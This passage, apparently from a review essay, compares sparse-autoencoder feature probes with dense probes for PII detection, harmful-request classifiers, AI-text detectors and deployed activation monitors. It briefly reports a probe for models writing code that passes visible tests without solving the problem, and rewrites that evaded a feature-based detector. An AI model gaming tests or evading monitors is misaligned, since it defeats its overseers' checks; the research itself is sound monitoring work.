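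The unguided SAE needed about 41 features on average to match the guided SAE's single feature. It needed hundreds for IP addresses, usernames and telephone numbers. Rakuten's detector also uses an SAE trained without labels. If that SAE spreads telephone numbers over hundreds of features too, the detector's random forest is probably combining many weak signals rather than relying on one phone-number feature. However, Rakuten's SAE differs in design and training data, so it may have cleaner features for PII.

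The comparison between guided and unguided SAEs leaves out the obvious baseline, a dense probe. A reserved feature is very nearly a dense probe itself, since it takes a weighted sum of the raw activations, maps it to a value between 0 and 1, and learns its weights from labels with the same loss as logistic regression. Unlike a dense probe, it also competes with the SAE's other features to be active and has to help reconstruct the activations. Neither difference seems likely to make it a more accurate classifier.

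The improvement may therefore come from the labels alone. Dense probes, which also learn from labels, clearly beat the best SAE in *SynthSAEBench*. Härle and colleagues also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small text model, for a different part of their study. It was 99% accurate on personal information and 88% accurate on Shakespearean style. It may not have been scored the same way as the single features, but the figures suggest a conventional classifier would have been a hard baseline to beat, at least for personal information.

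*ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) used labels to train an SAE on images instead of text. The SAE was trained on the vectors that CLIP, a model of images and captions, produces for photographs in 1,000 categories. While it learns the features, it also learns a table of which features belong to which categories, and one feature can belong to several. In theory, the best table assigns a feature to a category when the feature is active much more often in that category's photographs than in photographs overall, which is close to how *Qwen-Scope* picks toxicity features. To classify a photograph, the SAE picks the category that has the largest share of the active features.

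The best version classified 79.9% of photographs correctly, compared with 76.0% for the best unsupervised SAE. Its reconstructions were less accurate, explaining 86.4% of the variance compared with 89.9%. A control with shuffled labels reconstructed the vectors well but classified no better than chance, so the gain in accuracy comes from the labels.

Stępień and colleagues put the unsupervised SAEs at a serious disadvantage by giving them the same scoring rule, with a table estimated after training. A BatchTopK SAE classified only 0.2% of photographs correctly this way, even though it preserved 97% of the variance. Its features almost certainly still contained the category information, and a logistic regression could probably have found much of it. The main comparison also has no dense probe on CLIP's own vectors, so it doesn't show whether the SAE improved classification.

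An SAE is attractive partly because it can supply features for a target nobody had in mind when training it. Using labels in training gives up some of this advantage, because a guided SAE reserves features only for the concepts on its list, and adding one means training the SAE again. Härle and colleagues acknowledge that guidance requires labels earlier and that supervising many concepts quickly becomes impractical. They also point out that developers need labels to find the right features in an ordinary SAE, so for one known target, a guided SAE may need no more labelled data.

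The larger loss is that a reserved feature gets its name from the label, while people name ordinary features by reading the text that activates them. In the anthrax example, the negative weight on a separate formatting feature revealed the classifier's mistake. In a guided SAE, the feature called "harmful" can learn the same pattern without its name changing. Most of the SAE's other features are still unsupervised, so a developer could inspect those for signs of the mistake, but the feature used for classification would be as hard to check as a dense probe.

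## Which conditions favoured features in the two cases

Features beat raw activations at Rakuten, which Goodfire did not expect and which does not happen on most other tasks. Goodfire's report gives four possible reasons: an unusually large shift from synthetic to real messages, Japanese text, a small SAE, and labels on single tokens instead of whole texts. Its follow-up experiments and a later interview suggest that noisy training labels may also have favoured features. In Anthropic's experiment, adding biology text to the SAE's training data improved most results, which suggests that training the SAE on data close to the task also helps.

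Several of these conditions held at Rakuten at the same time, so the detector's success can't by itself show which of them mattered.

### Noisy labels

Myra Deng, a co-author of the report, attributed much of the Rakuten result to a noisier dataset on the Latent Space podcast in February 2026, and said that features had shown no such advantage where Goodfire had good data. She said Goodfire had first tried SAE probes on several detection tasks, including hallucinations, harmful intent and PII, and that in many cases probes on raw activations seemed to do better. She gave no figures, but her account is fairly credible because she was admitting a weakness in a method her company had promoted.

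Features could be robust to label noise because the SAE learns them before anyone supplies labels. Wrong labels can change how much a classifier relies on a phone-number feature, but not which tokens activate it.

In a simplified example, a decision tree sorts tokens into groups and gives each group its majority label. If there are two classes, a group has $n$ tokens ($n$ being odd), and each label is wrong with probability $q$ independently of the others, then the chance that the group gets the wrong label is

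$$\Pr(\text{wrong majority}) = \sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, q^{\,j}\,(1-q)^{n-j}$$

When a quarter of the labels are wrong, the chance that wrong labels form a majority is about 10% in a group of 5 tokens but only 0.3% in a group of 25. A tree that has a phone-number feature can collect a large group of phone-number tokens with one split. A tree on raw activations may need many splits to find the same tokens, leaving small groups in which a few wrong labels can form a majority. A random forest is less affected than a single tree because it averages many trees.

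The protection works only against random labelling mistakes. If the labels consistently marked company names as personal names, a clean company-name feature would make it easier for the classifier to learn that mistake.

Goodfire tested the effect of noise by corrupting the training data at eight rates from 1% to 50%. It changed the labels on random PII tokens to a different type of PII, such as from a name to an address. SAE probes generally did better than activation probes across these rates, including on English-only data. That looks like good evidence that noise favours features, because English-only data was the main exception to their advantage with the original labels.

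The classifiers may also have changed between the two comparisons. The label-noise experiments used random forests for both feature and activation probes, except for the Japanese activation probe, which used XGBoost. XGBoost had worked best on raw activations in the main experiment, so using a random forest may have put the English activation probe at a disadvantage. If features were already ahead in English with only 1% of labels wrong, the choice of classifier is a likelier reason than the noise, because so few wrong labels would hardly be enough to reverse a ranking.

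The use of decision trees may have favoured features. When Bricken and colleagues tested decision trees on the bioweapons prompts, trees trained on features did better than trees trained on raw activations, but both did worse than logistic regression. Goodfire's label-noise experiments don't include logistic regression, which was most often the best method on raw activations in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests.

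The kind of label noise also matters. Confusing a phone number with an address makes no difference to a filter that deletes all PII, and Goodfire's partial-match score does not penalize it. Training labels that mark real PII as harmless text would do more damage, because a detector trained on them would learn to let PII through. Goodfire's experiment did not include such labels.

Kantamneni and colleagues, by contrast, found no average advantage for features under label noise, although their SAE probe did better in many individual cases. They got the same overall result on Llama 3.1 8B, the model used in Rakuten's detector, so the choice of language model probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

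The two experiments differ in most other ways.

| | Goodfire | Kantamneni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Five labels, one per token | Yes or no, one per text |
| Wrong labels | One PII type swapped for another | Yes and no swapped |
| Classifier | Mostly random forests | Logistic regression |
| Result | Features generally better | No average gain from features |

The same corruption rate has different effects in the two cases. Flipping half of the yes-or-no labels leaves no information in them, but when half of the PII labels are swapped evenly among the three wrong types, the correct type still has 50% of the labels and each wrong type has only about 17%.

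Label noise is therefore a plausible explanation, and someone close to the project believes it, but neither experiment isolates its effect. Goodfire added errors to its training data without reporting how many the data already contained. A more direct test would be to correct the original labels, retrain both kinds of probe, and check whether the features' lead on real messages shrinks.

### The shift from synthetic to real messages

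Messages written by a language model contain patterns that customers' messages lack. If the synthetic phone numbers nearly always follow the words "you can reach me at", for example, a dense probe could learn to rely partly on that phrase, and would then miss numbers that customers type without any introduction. An SAE trained on web pages is exposed to phone numbers in many contexts, so a classifier that uses its phone-number features should depend less on the phrase.

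The effect of a shift on the comparison is the change in the features' lead. If $A$ is a probe's accuracy, this is

$$D = \big(A_{\text{features}} - A_{\text{raw}}\big)_{\text{shifted data}} - \big(A_{\text{features}} - A_{\text{raw}}\big)_{\text{familiar data}}$$

A positive $D$ means that the shift favours features. $D$ was positive when Goodfire compared SAE probes with activation probes at Rakuten, and for Anthropic's translated and encoded prompts. It was negative for Anthropic's human-written prompts and when Smith and colleagues tested detection of harmful intent on new jailbreaks.

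Anthropic's human-written prompts are the closest parallel to Rakuten's real messages. In both cases, researchers trained classifiers on synthetic text and tested them on human-written text, yet features gained in one case and lost in the other. The move from synthetic to human text therefore doesn't by itself explain Rakuten's result.

In Goodfire's comparison by language, SAE probes already beat activation probes on mixed English and Japanese data from the training distribution. Distribution shift therefore wasn't fully necessary for the advantage, though it seems to have widened it.

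Goodfire's test sets isolate the effect of changing the data, because the probes stayed the same. They don't show which part of the change mattered, since the real messages differed in format, length and mix of PII types all at once. Goodfire suspects that its shift was larger than those in earlier work, but nobody has measured the shifts on a common scale. The size of a shift may also matter less than whether the relevant features stay active. Translating "living room" into French is a small change for a human reader, but it deactivated the feature that Kantamneni and colleagues' probe relied on.

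### Japanese text

Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support Japanese. Goodfire suggests that this helped the features but does not explain how. The SAE may supply knowledge about Japanese that the labelled examples lack. It had already learned recurring patterns from a large amount of unlabelled Japanese text, whereas a dense probe has to learn how Llama represents a Japanese address from the labelled examples alone.

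Goodfire compared the probes separately by language, on data from the training distribution:

| Data | Did SAE probes beat activation probes? |
|---|---|
| English only | No |
| Japanese only | Yes |
| English and Japanese | Yes |

This fits the explanation, but the Japanese runs also differed from the others in model and SAE. They used the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions, instead of the base version. Their SAE also had a slightly different design, with 32 features per activation entry instead of 8. Goodfire warns that the Japanese results are not directly comparable with the rest. Features did perform better within the Japanese runs, but the model or the SAE could explain the contrast with English.

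Anthropic and Kantamneni and colleagues both tested probes on translated text, with opposite results, so Goodfire isn't quite right when it contrasts its work with earlier studies by saying they considered only English. Those probes had to transfer to languages missing from their labelled data, which is harder than the task for Rakuten's probes, which trained on labelled examples in both languages.

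Differences in SAE training data might explain why some of these findings differ. Goodfire included Japanese text in its SAE's training data, and many features of Claude 3 Sonnet respond to the same concept in several languages. But the "living room" feature came from an SAE trained mostly on English. Features may help in another language only if the SAE has learned to recognize the concept in that language. Goodfire could test this by removing only the Japanese text from the SAE's training data and keeping the model, the SAE design and the labelled messages the same.

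### A small dictionary

Rakuten's SAE has eight features for every entry in the activation vector, a ratio called the expansion factor. Goodfire notes that most earlier work used a ratio of 32, and expects larger SAEs to generalize worse when the probe has little training data.

Feature splitting can make a probe on a larger SAE generalize less well from synthetic training messages. A small SAE may have one feature for phone numbers, while a larger one may have separate features for numbers in email signatures, on contact pages and in lists. If the synthetic messages contain phone numbers only in email signatures, a probe on the larger SAE may never learn to use the other two features.

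This makes sense, but Goodfire didn't vary the expansion factor alone, and the available results count against the idea. The ratios below for Kantamneni and colleagues are calculated from the sizes of their SAEs and of the models' activation vectors.

| Experiment | Features per activation entry | Did features beat raw activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire, mixed languages | 8 | Yes |
| Goodfire, Japanese only | 32 | Yes |
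| Kantamneni and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | About 5, 37 and 290 | Not on average |
| Kantamneni and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | Not on average |

Features outperformed the alternatives in Japanese with the large expansion factor. They did not in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests with an expansion factor even smaller than Rakuten's. Their main label-noise experiment also used the smallest of those SAEs. Over all their datasets, SAE size made little difference.

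Goodfire's idea could still hold for unfamiliar data, the case Goodfire was concerned with. Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE sizes on familiar data and used only the middle-sized Gemma SAE in their tests of distribution shift. A small SAE could have helped on Rakuten's real messages, but nobody has tested that separately.

### Labels on tokens

A probe that classifies a whole message needs evidence from all of it in one place. Language models often combine such evidence near the end of the message, where a dense probe can use it. A detector that labels tokens can instead detect a phone number at the tokens that make it up, and an SAE is likely to have a feature that activates on them.

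Goodfire says that Kantamneni and colleagues and Smith and colleagues instead classified whole prompts with max-pooled features. But most of Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments used only the last token, and Smith and colleagues tried a fixed token as well as max pooling. Avoiding pooling is therefore not enough to make features outperform the alternatives.

Token labels also make the task easier for dense probes, which no longer have to find one relevant token among hundreds. Deng listed PII among the tasks on which raw activations had often done better, but didn't say whether those probes labelled tokens or whole texts.

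How simple the target is may matter more than where the labels are placed. Smith and colleagues note that SAE probes did relatively well in Kantamneni and colleagues' study when a single feature closely matched the target. They make a similar point about a 2024 experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, in which features worked better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). Goodfire cites the same experiment as a precedent for its own result. An email address is also a simple target, whereas harmful intent depends on what the user wants and what the answer would make possible.

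A target that seems simple to people can still be spread across many SAE features, so simplicity doesn't fully explain which conditions favoured features either. Härle and colleagues' ordinary SAE needed hundreds of features to match one guided feature for telephone numbers.

Nobody has isolated the effect of token labels, though Rakuten's synthetic messages would make this easy. Researchers could train one set of probes to label the tokens and another to decide whether each message contains any PII, using the same SAE and the same kinds of classifier. If features performed better only at labelling tokens, the token labels would be the likely reason.

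### SAE training data close to the task

Training data is the only explanation that has been tested fairly directly. Anthropic compared SAEs trained with and without extra biology data. The extra data improved the features on most test sets, but the comparison doesn't show that this data is why the features beat raw activations on some of those sets.

Rakuten's detector worked without such data. Goodfire trained its main SAE on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and on the Japanese part of a similar collection called OpenWebText. The training data probably included plenty of names, phone numbers and addresses, since these are common on web pages, while bioweapons are a much rarer subject.

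Data that resembles the task in format may also help, but only to a limited extent. Smith and colleagues found that training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked about as well as fine-tuning the old ones. Randomly resetting some of the existing features to make room for chat-specific ones made no clear difference.

On unfamiliar prompts, probing the SAE's reconstructions instead of the raw activations caused a loss of 0.048 before fine-tuning and 0.039 after. The wrong kind of training text therefore seems to account for only a small part of the loss.

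### How an SAE can miss the target

SAEs are trained without labels. This protects their features against noise, but it also means that an SAE learns whatever helps to reconstruct the activations, which may not include the concept a developer needs. On the Latent Space podcast, Mark Bissell, Deng's colleague, called this the blessing and the curse of unsupervised methods. He said that developers who already know which behaviour they want to target are often better off training a probe for it than hoping that a suitable feature turns up.

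In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of them. SAEs did much better on the artificial activations in *SynthSAEBench*, so the share recovered depends heavily on how researchers construct the data. The true features of real language models are unknown, so it is hard to know which dataset is more realistic.

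An SAE can also learn a concept that is close to the target but not identical to it. A commenter on Smith and colleagues' post imagined a feature for "schmarmful intent", which agrees with harmful intent on nearly all the training examples. A probe could use this feature successfully until it was applied to prompts on which the two differ. The feature might even accurately reflect one of the model's own concepts. A reply to Kantamneni and Engels' post made the same point about their results, which are consistent with SAEs capturing the model's own concepts and not the ones people want to detect.

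Whether this hurts a classifier depends on the quality of the labels. With good labels, a dense probe can learn exactly where the developer's concept and the nearest feature differ, so a probe limited to features loses accuracy. Those differences are hard to distinguish from mistakes when the labels are bad, and a roughly correct feature may then be more reliable. This is a hypothesis, but it would explain why Deng saw features do well on noisy data and badly on clean data.

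### Whether a perfect SAE would do better

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, questioned in 2025 whether experiments like Smith and colleagues' can reveal much about SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into features people can understand, probes on a few of those features might not generalize much better than dense probes. In his view, the experiments instead tested the claim that a classifier generalizes better if it depends on only a few sensible concepts, and he thought the arguments for that claim were fairly weak to begin with. If the claim is false, that counts against interpretability in general as a way to improve classifiers, not against SAEs in particular.

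The formatting mistake in Anthropic's bioweapons classifier illustrates his point, because the feature behind it seems to have represented formatting requests well. A better SAE would have represented them at least as clearly, so the classifier could still have made the same mistake.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the harmful-intent study, replied that his lower opinion of SAEs also rested on other evidence, including known defects such as missing features. He argued that if the case for SAEs is their usefulness, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy with SAE probes that came close to dense ones, but he took a clear gap to mean that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because the model has no real concept of harmful intent or because the SAEs were bad at finding it.

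Smith and colleagues had partly conceded Marks's point in the post itself, saying they were much less sure that even an ideal SAE should win on unfamiliar data. But their test on reconstructions supports Nanda. The dense probe in that test could use everything the SAE had preserved, so its lower score can't come from being limited to a few features. The SAE must have lost or distorted useful information.

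Marks agreed that poor reconstructions and unclear features count against SAEs specifically. He clarified that his objection applies to experiments that merely restrict a probe to a few features. He considers it a fair test of interpretability if people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones the classifier may use.

Goodfire doesn't describe choosing features in this way for Rakuten's detector, so the detector's success isn't evidence for the use of interpretability that Marks has in mind. Its success also doesn't require an SAE that has found the model's true concepts. Another participant in the discussion compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups without labels, and Marks largely agreed. Rakuten's classifier may be able to resist noisy labels with little more than features that put different phone numbers in the same group.

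## What readable features add to a classifier

A classifier built on features might be worth using even when it is no more accurate than one built on raw activations, because a person can see what it relies on. Developers could then catch a mistake before it does harm, and anyone the classifier flags could learn why. The best-known example of catching a mistake this way comes from Anthropic's bioweapons experiment.

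### The formatting feature

After training their classifier, Bricken and colleagues looked up the prompts that activated its most important features. One feature with a large negative weight, which pushed the classifier's output toward "harmless", was active on requests for academic formatting. This looked suspicious because the format someone requests has no obvious bearing on whether the answer is dangerous.

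The team then counted how often the feature was active in each test set. In the first three synthetic sets, it was active on 10% to 15% of the prompts, and a large majority of those were harmless. The training prompts came from the same distribution as one of these sets, so the classifier had learned a pattern that was present in its data but had nothing to do with bioweapons.

Next, the team set the feature to zero and retrained the classifier. Scores fell on most of the synthetic test sets and stayed about the same on the human-written one. The drop doesn't show that the classifier needed the feature, because the feature may only have let it exploit a correlation in the test sets. Suppose that 120 prompts in a test set ask for academic formatting and 100 of them are harmless. When the other evidence is unclear, labeling one of these prompts "harmless" is right five times out of six. Without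 the feature, the classifier can't use this correlation, so its score falls even though its decisions have a more sensible basis.

A developer who went by the synthetic test scores would therefore have kept the faulty feature. The human-written prompts gave no reason to keep or remove it. A person had to read the prompts to notice that something was wrong.

The same pattern also misled the raw-activation classifier, but it was visible only in the feature classifier. Because the fault was in the training data, balancing the formatting across harmful and harmless prompts should help both classifiers. Deleting the feature helps only the feature classifier, and other features may still carry part of the pattern.

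### Small decision trees

A logistic regression on features can still have hundreds of weights to read. Bricken and colleagues also trained decision trees, and drew a simplified one of depth two to show how easy they are to follow. Its three features represent dangerous pathogens, making something airborne, and keeping a pathogen viable. The thresholds are all close to zero, so each test effectively checks whether a feature is active. Each prompt goes through only two tests, and a person can check all four possible paths in a minute.

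Bricken and colleagues scored trees with a depth of five, which worked best on the validation set, and these did worse than logistic regression. The team gives no score for the depth-two tree, but it is presumably less accurate still.

Another drawback of small trees is that they give a monitor's operator few thresholds to choose from. A tree of depth $d$ has at most $2^d$ endpoints and gives every prompt at the same endpoint the same score. A tree of depth two therefore produces at most four different scores, which allow at most three thresholds besides flagging everything or nothing. If none of these has an acceptable false-positive rate, the operator has no intermediate threshold to try. Bricken and colleagues suggest such trees for situations where understanding matters more than performance, which seems right, but few misuse monitors are in that situation.

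### An auditable detector of AI-written text

The argument applies better to detectors of AI-written text, because teachers and journal editors use them to judge people, and an accused student has good reason to ask for the evidence. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania and Google DeepMind built a detector that uses only features with tested descriptions.

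The researchers took activations from four layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features at each layer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap language model, wrote a short description of each feature from snippets of text. The same model then used the description to estimate how active the feature was on each of 50 texts. The researchers kept a feature only if these estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with its actual activity. They max-pooled the remaining features and trained a logistic regression on them, with an L1 penalty set so that 30 to 100 features would contribute to a typical verdict.

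The team tested three versions. One used SAEs on a copy of Gemma that the team had fine-tuned to detect AI text. The other two used the original Gemma, one with Google's SAEs as released and the other with SAEs that the team had trained further on the texts in the detection dataset. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

| Detector | Familiar texts | COLING test set | RAID test set |
|---|---|---|---|
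| Fine-tuned Gemma, no SAE | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Counts of grammar, punctuation and similar traits | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
| Features of fine-tuned Gemma | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
| Features of original Gemma, further-trained SAEs | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Features of original Gemma, released SAEs | 89.4 | 80.9 | 89.8 |

Converting the fine-tuned detector into readable features lowered its score on familiar texts by about one point. Like the original, the converted detector performed poorly on the COLING test set.

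The original Gemma's features did surprisingly well on unfamiliar texts. At a 5% false-positive rate on the COLING test set, the version with further-trained SAEs caught 89% of the AI-written texts, while fine-tuned Gemma caught 53%. This is good evidence that a readable detector can be accurate, but weak evidence that the features made it accurate. Dugan and colleagues suspect that Gemma had already learned to separate AI-written from human text before fine-tuning. If so, a dense probe on the original Gemma might have done equally well, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

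Keeping only the well-described features barely reduced performance for the further-trained SAEs. For the released SAEs, it lowered recall on the COLING test set from 82% to 61% at the same 5% false-positive rate.

The team then audited a detector of AI-written peer reviews. Every classifier they trained on this task was almost perfect, including the one that counts grammar and punctuation, which made them suspect that the dataset was too easy. The audited version gave weight to only 52 features in its GPT-4o variant. Some of the most influential features were very narrow:

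| Description of the feature | Points towards | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double colons after bold section headers | GPT-4o | 11 | 54,293 |
| Opening square bracket in a list | Llama | 7 | 22,541 |
| The word "thorough" | Llama | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | Human | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "See" as a pointer to another passage | Human | 42,744 | 755 |

It is debatable whether the double colons are a flaw, and a journal editor can consider the question only because the feature is visible. Dugan and colleagues argue that a formatting quirk is legitimate evidence if AI-written text has it consistently across contexts, and they leave the decision to whoever runs the detector. For a journal that wants to catch AI reviews in general, the quirk looks like a poor basis for an accusation, because another model or prompt may not produce it.

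Readability also helps people who want to evade the detector. Dugan and colleagues gave Gemini a list of the features that had most influenced the verdict on a text and asked it to rewrite the text accordingly. After up to three rounds of rewriting, the three versions of the Llama peer-review detector misclassified as human 60%, 22% and 97% of the AI reviews they had previously caught. An operator can keep the features secret, but that also hides them from an accused reviewer.

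### Inspecting data and dense probes

The formatting mistake was found during development, before the classifier would have had to run on live traffic. A developer could therefore use an SAE to find faults in the data, fix them, and then deploy a dense probe.

Smith and colleagues did much the same in their study of harmful intent, although they weren't planning a deployment. One of the best features for separating their harmful and harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. They then used the cleaned data for both the dense probe and the SAE probes. They doubt they would have noticed the problem using only dense probes, unless they had read through the data. They also point out that the SAE doesn't have to come from the monitored model. The fault is in the texts, so a developer can inspect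 them with any open model that has SAEs.

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts that nobody specified in advance, such as a spurious correlation in a medical prediction model, even if they are less effective for acting on known concepts.

An SAE may not be necessary for finding faults in a dataset either. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a dataset for telling ChatGPT's writing from people's, and found an SAE feature with an AUC of 0.82 that responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The team then ran an ordinary dense probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text. It scored highest on punctuation, which would have led them to the same fault.

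Anthropic's experiment offers some evidence that features make the search for a classifier's faults easier. When Bricken and colleagues instead examined the raw activation entries with the largest weights, they found patterns that affected both classifiers much less than the formatting did. But single entries are hard to interpret, and running the whole probe over a large body of text is a better method. As Kantamneni and colleagues argue, this method still mostly reveals the strongest pattern, whereas a feature classifier lists many separately. Kantamneni and Engels add that the search was considerably easier in practice with SAEs, because tools such as Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their descriptions, already exist.

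An SAE can also help to explain a dense probe directly. With the notation used earlier, an activation vector is the sum of its active features' decoder vectors, a constant and the residual. Substituting this into the score of a dense probe with weights $\mathbf{w}$ and bias $b$ gives

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b = \sum_i f_i\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i) + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r} + (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c} + b)$$

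Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution to the score. The term $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}$ is the part of the score that the features can't explain. An SAE probe has no such term, so its list of contributions is exact.

SAE features can leave most of a probe's score unexplained. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that detects when a model writes code to pass the visible tests without solving the problem. Only 26% of the probe's margin, its score before the threshold, came through the SAE's reconstruction. Removing the features that best matched the probe changed about a third of its classifications on reconstructed activations but almost none on the real ones, so an explanation based on those features would have sounded convincing but been mostly wrong.

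The list of features also depends on the method used to choose them. For a probe that detects whether statements are true, Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by how well they aligned with the probe, $|\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i|$, and then by a method that also took their activity into account. The two lists of 16 shared only three features, because a feature can align well with a probe but rarely be active. Running the probe's weights through the SAE's encoder, as if they were an activation vector, is worse because feature values can't be negative, so the encoder can't represent evidence of harmlessness. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) warns that the same shortcut is misleading for steering vectors, which developers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

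Retraining a classifier can change which features matter most to it without changing its accuracy, so even a correct list of those features may not stay correct. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic regressions with four strengths of regularization, and all were at least 98% accurate on the training data. But the 30 most important features of the most strongly regularized probe included only about four of the unregularized probe's top 30. There is no obvious reason why SAE probes would be different.

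Classifying with a dense probe and using an SAE to inspect the data gives much of the benefit of readable features. Deploying an SAE probe instead makes most sense when someone, such as an accused student, needs an exact account of an individual verdict.

### How far to trust the labels

All of this depends on knowing what a feature responds to, and the descriptions are often wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, although its description read "names of researchers and scientific authors". A developer who trusted the description would probably have deleted the feature as spurious.

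*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two more examples of mislabelled features from Neuronpedia. One feature had a description about web development but responded to Dart, a programming language. Another was described as responding to third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. In both cases, texts that a language model wrote from the published description did not activate the feature. The paper uses these examples to promote its own labelling method, so they are weak evidence of how common such errors are.

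Dugan and colleagues made a rough check of some of their feature descriptions by having language models turn them into text-matching rules, then comparing the matches with the features' real activity. About half the descriptions were nearly perfect. The others were too broad to varying degrees, even though all came from the same labelling process. For example, a feature might respond to "Tom" only after "Hello", but if "Tom" never appears elsewhere in the dataset, the description will be just "Tom" and still get a perfect score.

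A feature can also miss texts that fit its description. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) showed a language model 15 passages that activated a feature and asked for ten similar ones. Of 1,347 features with excellent description scores, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. People judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the originals, about the same as for passages that did activate it (83%). Features in larger SAEs missed more of the new passages on average.

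Six percent is more significant than it looks because Tian and colleagues had already excluded most features, either for being too rare or for becoming inactive when the passage was shortened. For a safety classifier, missing a harmful request is also the more dangerous error. A feature described as "harmful requests" is reassuring to see in a monitor, but the description doesn't show which harmful requests the feature misses.

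Description scores are inconclusive. *DECODE* (2026) notes that there are no correct descriptions to compare with, and that different scores can disagree about the same description. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that in many settings these scores don't distinguish SAEs for a trained language model from SAEs for a model with random weights. This is a serious problem for understanding the language model, but it matters less for auditing a classifier, where a description only has to predict when the feature is active.

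Dugan and colleagues tested their descriptions more directly by asking Gemini to rewrite texts to remove one described feature and change nothing else. If the description is right, the detector's score should change about as much as it does when the feature is set to zero. The rank correlation between the two changes was 0.69 to 0.81 on peer reviews. It was only 0.36 to 0.62 on general texts, partly because many common features in those texts respond to punctuation that a rewrite can hardly avoid.

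Reading the passages themselves is safer, and it is how Bricken and colleagues found the formatting feature. This takes time, but it is only necessary for the few dozen features that most affect the classifier.

### Reading a random forest

Rakuten's random forest is harder to read than a list of weights, mainly because it can contain so many tests. A hypothetical forest of 100 trees, each of depth five, can contain up to 3,100 tests (31 per tree), and each token passes through up to 500 of them before it gets a label. A developer also can't look up a single weight for each feature.

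Developers can still learn from a forest by ranking the features by how much the trees depend on them, or by setting one to zero and seeing which verdicts change. If a feature for the phrase "you can reach me at" ranked near the top for phone numbers, they would know to check the synthetic data. Goodfire may have done something like this in its unpublished analysis of the detector. Such a ranking is good enough for finding faults in the data, but it doesn't explain each verdict in a way a person could follow and dispute.

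A simpler classifier sometimes loses very little accuracy. Dugan and colleagues also trained XGBoost on their SAE features and found that logistic regression generally did about as well, which suggests that the features' effects mostly add up and seldom depend on one another. Rakuten was probably right to give up some readability for accuracy, since customers are unlikely to demand to know why a filter removed their phone number.

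## What companies now run in production

By the end of 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all reported monitors that read their models' internal activations. Most of these monitors don't seem to use SAE features, so Rakuten's detector is still unusual.

| System | What it looks for | SAE features? | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's probes | Requests for help with cyberattacks | No | Live in Gemini |
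| Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers | Help with weapons of mass destruction | No | Trial run on real traffic |
| OpenAI's probes | Misbehaviour by its own models | Probably not | Live, largely inside the company |
| Goodfire's monitors | Malicious hacking sessions | Probably not | Test results for a product |
| Anthropic's text-translating monitors | Problems a model doesn't put into words | No | Live |
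| Anthropic's transcript search | Misbehaviour during training | Yes | Training transcripts |

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that their findings had informed the misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. The paper's probes, built for Gemini 2.5 Flash, use raw activations from one middle layer and classify only what the user typed. The deployed probes may differ in detail.

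Long inputs were the main difficulty. The team kept most of the training data short and changed how the probe combines information across tokens. Training on long prompts also helped, but it cost more than ten times as much for similar results.

An attention probe gives every token at least a little weight. Suppose that one harmful token gets 100 times the weight of a harmless one. In a prompt of 100 tokens it has about half of the total weight, but in a prompt of 10,000 tokens it has only 1%. The team's MultiMax probe avoids this by using only the highest-scoring tokens:

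$$s = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_t \, \mathbf{v}_h \cdot \mathbf{y}_t$$

Here $\mathbf{y}_t$ is a token's activation vector after a small neural network has transformed it, and each of the $H$ vectors $\mathbf{v}_h$ responds to a different kind of evidence. Adding harmless tokens can't lower the score but can raise it by chance, so the probe the team selected for its main comparison instead takes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average.

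Both designs score the tokens before taking a maximum, so they avoid the problem with max-pooled raw activations in Anthropic's 2024 experiment.

The best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro when the team prompted those models to do the same job. Combining a probe with Flash worked better still. The combination, called a cascade, has two thresholds. It allows a prompt that scores below the lower one, flags a prompt that scores above the upper one, and asks Flash about the rest. If the cascade passes on a share $p$ of the prompts, and they are of typical length, its cost per prompt is

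$$c_{\text{cascade}} = c_{\text{probe}} + p \, c_{\text{Flash}}$$

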